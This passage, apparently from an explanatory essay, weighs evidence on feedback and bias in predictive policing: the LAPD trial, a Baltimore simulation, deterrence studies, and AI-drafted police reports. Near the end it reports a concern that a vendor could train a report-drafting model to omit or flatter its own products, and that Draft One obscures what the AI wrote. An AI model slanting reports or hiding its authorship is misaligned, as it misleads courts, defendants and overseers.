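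For comparison, he ran the algorithm on five complete sets of simulated crimes. Its estimates differed from set to set by chance alone. When he deleted less than about 20% of the crimes, the change was mostly too small to distinguish from this variation. Adding crimes had a noticeable effect sooner, at about 5%.

These thresholds are less reassuring than they seem. The gaps in real data can be much larger, since B has 48% fewer records than A for the same number of burglaries. Brantingham studied bias in how officers record crimes, not crimes that victims never report. He also deleted crimes at random, which he conceded was not very realistic, and said the results might differ if bias affected clusters of related crimes.

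Even a bias below his thresholds can change which places get patrols, because the software ranks places against one another. The ranking would stay much the same if every place lost 10% of its records, but not if only one did. If two places each average 100 crimes a year and their counts vary independently by about 10, each should rank higher, and get the only patrol, about half the time. If one of them steadily loses 10% of its records, it will rank higher in only about 23% of years. Clustered crimes make the counts vary more, which would weaken the effect but not remove it, because the missing records always count against the same place.

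Brantingham recognized part of this problem, writing that on a list of 20 hot spots, a small bias could swap the places ranked 20th and 21st, while a place at the top would probably keep its patrol. Places near the cutoff are therefore most at risk of losing protection, and a department would find mistakes there hardest to notice.

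## Do forecasting programs do worse than human planners using the same records?

Joh conceded that departments without software also repeat their past patrol patterns. A sergeant who assigns patrols from memory, or from pins on a map, draws on the same records as a forecasting program and may well send officers back to the same corners. Joh objected to software in particular because it hides the human choices in the data and lets officials pass off a patrol plan as the program's decision. Even if software is no worse than the sergeant at choosing where officers go, it could therefore make the choice harder to challenge.

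### The Los Angeles trial

The most direct comparison comes from an experiment in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes to patrol when they had time to spare. The boxes were chosen either by an algorithm, using the method PredPol later sold, or by a crime analyst, using whatever technology and intelligence the division had. A random draw decided which map officers received each day, and they were not told how it had been made.

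Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on human-planner days. The totals below add up their figures for the three divisions, with one division's counts adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| Arrests | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, whole divisions | 2,245 | 2,164 |
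| Latino people, whole divisions | 2,470 | 2,447 |
| White people, whole divisions | 755 | 714 |
| Black people, inside the boxes | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people, inside the boxes | 67 | 112 |
| White people, inside the boxes | 20 | 32 |

Across whole divisions, Black people made up 41% of these arrests on both kinds of day, and the researchers found no significant difference by race. But at least 94% of the arrests happened outside the boxes, so even a large change inside them would barely affect the totals.

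Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. The patrols may not have caused this, because the algorithm placed its boxes where there was about twice as much recorded crime, and officers would probably make more arrests in such places whoever chose them. Arrests per recorded crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. But this measure relies on the crime data Joh questioned. If past policing had inflated a neighborhood's crime records, the extra arrests there would look proportionate.

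The Black share of arrests inside the boxes rose from 49% to 56%. There were so few arrests that chance could easily explain the rise, but the trial was also too small to rule out a real one. In the Southwest division, arrests of white people fell from 110 on analyst days to 73 on algorithm days, while arrests of Black people fell only from 1,887 to 1,818. Taken alone, that drop in the white share would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but one such result is weak evidence when there are three groups in three divisions to compare.

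In the published version, Brantingham and colleagues disclosed that Brantingham and Mohler were founders and directors of PredPol. They acknowledged that their test could not show whether the arrests on both kinds of day were biased to begin with. The test also left out stops and searches that did not end in arrest, although only about 1.6% of the LAPD's contacts with the public are arrests. They warned that "pessimism may be warranted" if a program used arrests or discretionary offenses instead of reported burglaries and car thefts.

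In the trial, crime also fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, at the average amount of patrol time. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better than the analysts.

More seriously for Joh's argument, the trial did not test long-run feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that it did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the software. The design was also poorly suited to that question because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so any record that officers created on an algorithm day would also be available to the analyst the next morning. To measure a feedback loop, a department would have to keep some areas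 on the algorithm and others on analysts for months or years.

### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues used simulation to study the long-run question. They used Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, which they represented by maps of where past crimes were densest. One map used the past month of crime, and another used a longer history. Every simulated day, each method assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighborhoods, and the researchers added the crimes those officers detected to the next day's data. In half of the settings, they also added a random 40% of all crimes to represent reports from the public.

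The simulated officers were very good at finding crime. One officer detected half the crimes in a neighborhood, two detected three-quarters, and three detected seven-eighths. A neighborhood with no officers added nothing to the data unless the simulation included reports from the public.

The researchers tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the use of public reports, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. In seven settings, PredPol's method led police to detect the most crime, averaged over the 300 days. It also spread officers most fairly in six settings, with the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in police presence relative to recorded crime.

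PredPol's advantage may not last. Its distribution of officers among individual neighborhoods grew more unequal in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the map with the longer history. Inequality also grew faster under PredPol on most measures, though the racial gap in average police presence usually grew fastest under the one-month map. On the last day, police detected the most crime with the longer-history map in six settings. A department might therefore judge the software differently after a few months than after several years.

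The direction of the bias also varied. With aggravated assaults alone, the neighborhoods that most often got more than their share of police were all Black except Downtown. With all crime records, PredPol's method mostly oversupplied White neighborhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Feedback can evidently concentrate police in different places depending on which crimes a department includes, so a finding from Oakland's drug records may not apply to another city's burglaries.

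But "more than their share" means more than their share of recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's records as a complete list of the city's crimes. They acknowledged that this assumption is false, and Joh attacks it. If the police had missed many crimes in a Black neighborhood, the simulation would understate how many officers the neighborhood needed. Semsar and colleagues also assumed the same reporting rate in every neighborhood, so the simulation left out the differences in reporting that distorted the forecasts for Bogotá.

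The comparison is also between two statistical methods. A density map is a reasonable stand-in for ordinary hot-spot policing, but it doesn't account for a bar closing or a commander's dislike of a certain street. Only the Los Angeles trial tested forecasts against people's judgment.

### Do patrols prevent the crimes they would record?

The simulated patrols in Baltimore found crime but never prevented any. Real patrols may deter burglars. If they do, the feedback would tend to correct itself, because victims in a patrolled box would report fewer burglaries, the next forecast for the box would be lower, and the patrols would move elsewhere.

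In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found good evidence of deterrence in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. Its daytime PredPol forecasts originally drew on car break-ins, car thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about shots fired. In November 2019 the police added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the boxes officers saw. PredPol kept computing boxes from the original crime types in the background, but officers never saw those. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers were told to patrol with unseen boxes chosen by the same formula, adjusting for each place's usual and recent crime.

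Sending officers to the boxes prevented about 3 serious violent or property crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, a reduction of nearly 30%. Crime did not seem to move to the surrounding boxes, since the total also fell when Jabri included them.

Calls about shots fired rose by a little over 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, against an average of just under 0.5. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, but the evidence was weaker. Shots-fired calls were among the program's inputs, so the same patrols pushed one input up and others down. As Jabri concluded, the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the forecasts use. Deterrence is therefore a good answer to concerns about feedback in burglary forecasts, but a poor one when forecasts are based on crimes that police discover.

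Even for burglary, deterrence does not correct the original gap in recording. Districts A and B each have 100 burglaries a year, but A has 54 records and B has 28. If all the patrols go to A and prevent 30% of its burglaries, A will have 70 burglaries and about 38 records, while B's numbers stay the same. The difference in records will be smaller, but the program will still rank A first, even though B now has more burglaries.

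Jabri also found racial differences in arrests. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell in the patrolled boxes, but arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. The difference was statistically significant when she included the surrounding boxes, but only marginally significant for the patrolled boxes alone. She found some evidence that patrols led to more arrests of Black people for traffic incidents, and no clear disparity for serious property crime.

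She thought the results were consistent with officers enforcing the law more unequally inside the boxes. The fall in white arrests for violence could also mean that patrols deterred white offenders more, and arrest records are not enough to tell which explanation is right. She also did not compare the software with human planners, and officers might have behaved the same way in boxes drawn by an analyst. The jurisdiction did not record where its patrol cars went, so the rise in shots-fired calls is her main evidence that officers followed the maps at all.

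A trial in Pittsburgh suggests that what officers do on arrival matters a great deal. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) forecast small areas at risk of serious violence and had police patrol them in alternate weeks. Over a year, patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than comparison hot spots, a drop of 25.3%. The number of nonwhite victims fell by 39.7%. Under police policy, officers were to talk with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. They made four arrests in more than 24,000 patrols, so patrols like these add almost nothing to arrest records. The researchers also chose to forecast serious violence partly because reports of it depend less on whether police are nearby, which further limits feedback from patrols to forecasts. They cautioned that aggressive patrols in the same places could do substantial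 harm.

### Does software hide the decision?

Outsiders can rerun forecasting software, as Lum and Isaac did with PredPol's formula, but they can't rerun a commander's hunch. This gives software one clear advantage over human planners on Joh's charge of concealment. Joh noted that a commander can give reasons when a resident asks, but those may not be the real reasons, and the commander may not know how much habit influenced the choice.

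This advantage depends on outsiders having access to the formula, the records that went into it and some account of where officers then went. The Markup wrote in 2021 that there had been few independent reviews of predictive policing software, and attributed this to the companies that make it. Jabri got more access than most, but had to promise not to name the jurisdiction, so its residents cannot tell that her findings on arrests concern their own police.

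Learned models may also help examine the records themselves. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, used more than 1.8 million crime records from Mexico City, divided among 1,058 small areas. Their model learns which areas have similar records, including the hours and days when crimes occur. It then measures how much each area differs from the ones most like it, and a large difference marks the area for a closer look. The ranking of areas by this difference changed little when they varied the number of similar areas in each comparison.

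The method cannot recover crimes missing from the records, and its designers do not present a high score as direct evidence of underreporting. An area may stand out because it has a stadium or because its police classify offenses differently. The model seems just as likely to miss real underreporting. If victims in one district report few crimes of every kind, its records may look like those of a quiet district, and the model would not flag it. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that settling such questions takes independent evidence, such as a survey of victims. Still, the method uses software to expose choices in the data, and it gives departments a list of places to check, which most don't have.

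Joh's worry about responsibility is harder to test, because it concerns how officials explain themselves. A recent case is relevant, though it involved facial recognition, which searches photographs for a person's face and does not forecast crime. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's maker said that trained officers must independently corroborate a match. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's AI tools. The department changed its AI policy, so it did not escape responsibility entirely, but the blame was spread among a vendor and two agencies, and the police could not say exactly how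 the software had selected her.

### When software drafts the record

In 2017 Joh could assume that an officer wrote the police report, but some departments now use software to draft it. Axon's Draft One, the best-known product of this kind, uses a language model to turn body-camera audio into a draft, which the officer edits and signs. People still decide which encounters happen and get recorded, but the software generates many of the report's words.

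The main argument for AI-drafted police reports is that officers spend less time typing. A draft based on a recording could also preserve details that a tired officer would forget or prefer to leave out. However, a research review quoted by the ACLU cites a 2024 study that found that Draft One saved no time and a 2025 study in which another tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. This evidence is limited, and newer models may do better. But *How AI Integration Used by Law Enforcement Fails the Public*, published by Criminal Legal News in February 2026, questions whether saved time would make anyone safer, since officers might spend it on low-level stops. Such stops would also add discovered crime to the data.

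Green's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025), a brief for prosecutors, warned that AI report-writing tools are prone to error and could dilute accountability. Criminal Legal News makes a point close to Joh's, that an officer whose report proves false can blame the algorithm. In August 2026, Stanley's *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* added that a company could train its model to leave out the use of its own products or make them look good. Axon has a conflict of interest because it also makes Taser stun guns, but that does not show that any company has trained its model this way.

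Small departments would struggle to check for such problems. About three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and therefore very few technical staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

Other people's ability to check AI-drafted police reports depends on what records the software keeps. An EFF investigation, carried by Techdirt, found that it was often impossible to tell whether the AI or the officer wrote a given part of a Draft One report. EFF thought the product seemed designed to avoid audits. Policing Insight reported that some police chiefs did not know which of their own department's reports AI had drafted. *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*, in Kiowa County Press, reported that some departments had switched off a default setting that disclosed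 the use of AI.

California passed a law against this kind of concealment in October 2025. Police there must disclose the use of AI in a report, keep the first draft and maintain an audit trail. An analysis of the bill for the State Assembly had warned that officers might trust the software too much and review its drafts less critically. A defense lawyer can now compare the first draft with the final report to see what the officer changed, which isn't possible when an officer writes a report alone. AI drafting with good records could therefore make some police choices easier to see than before.

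The effect of software-drafted police reports on forecasts is uncertain. A place-based program like PredPol would not use the report's wording, but the draft could influence which offense the officer selects. If it describes a shove during a theft as an attack, for instance, the officer may file a robbery, which the next forecast will count. Without the first draft, nobody could later tell whether that choice began with the officer or the software.
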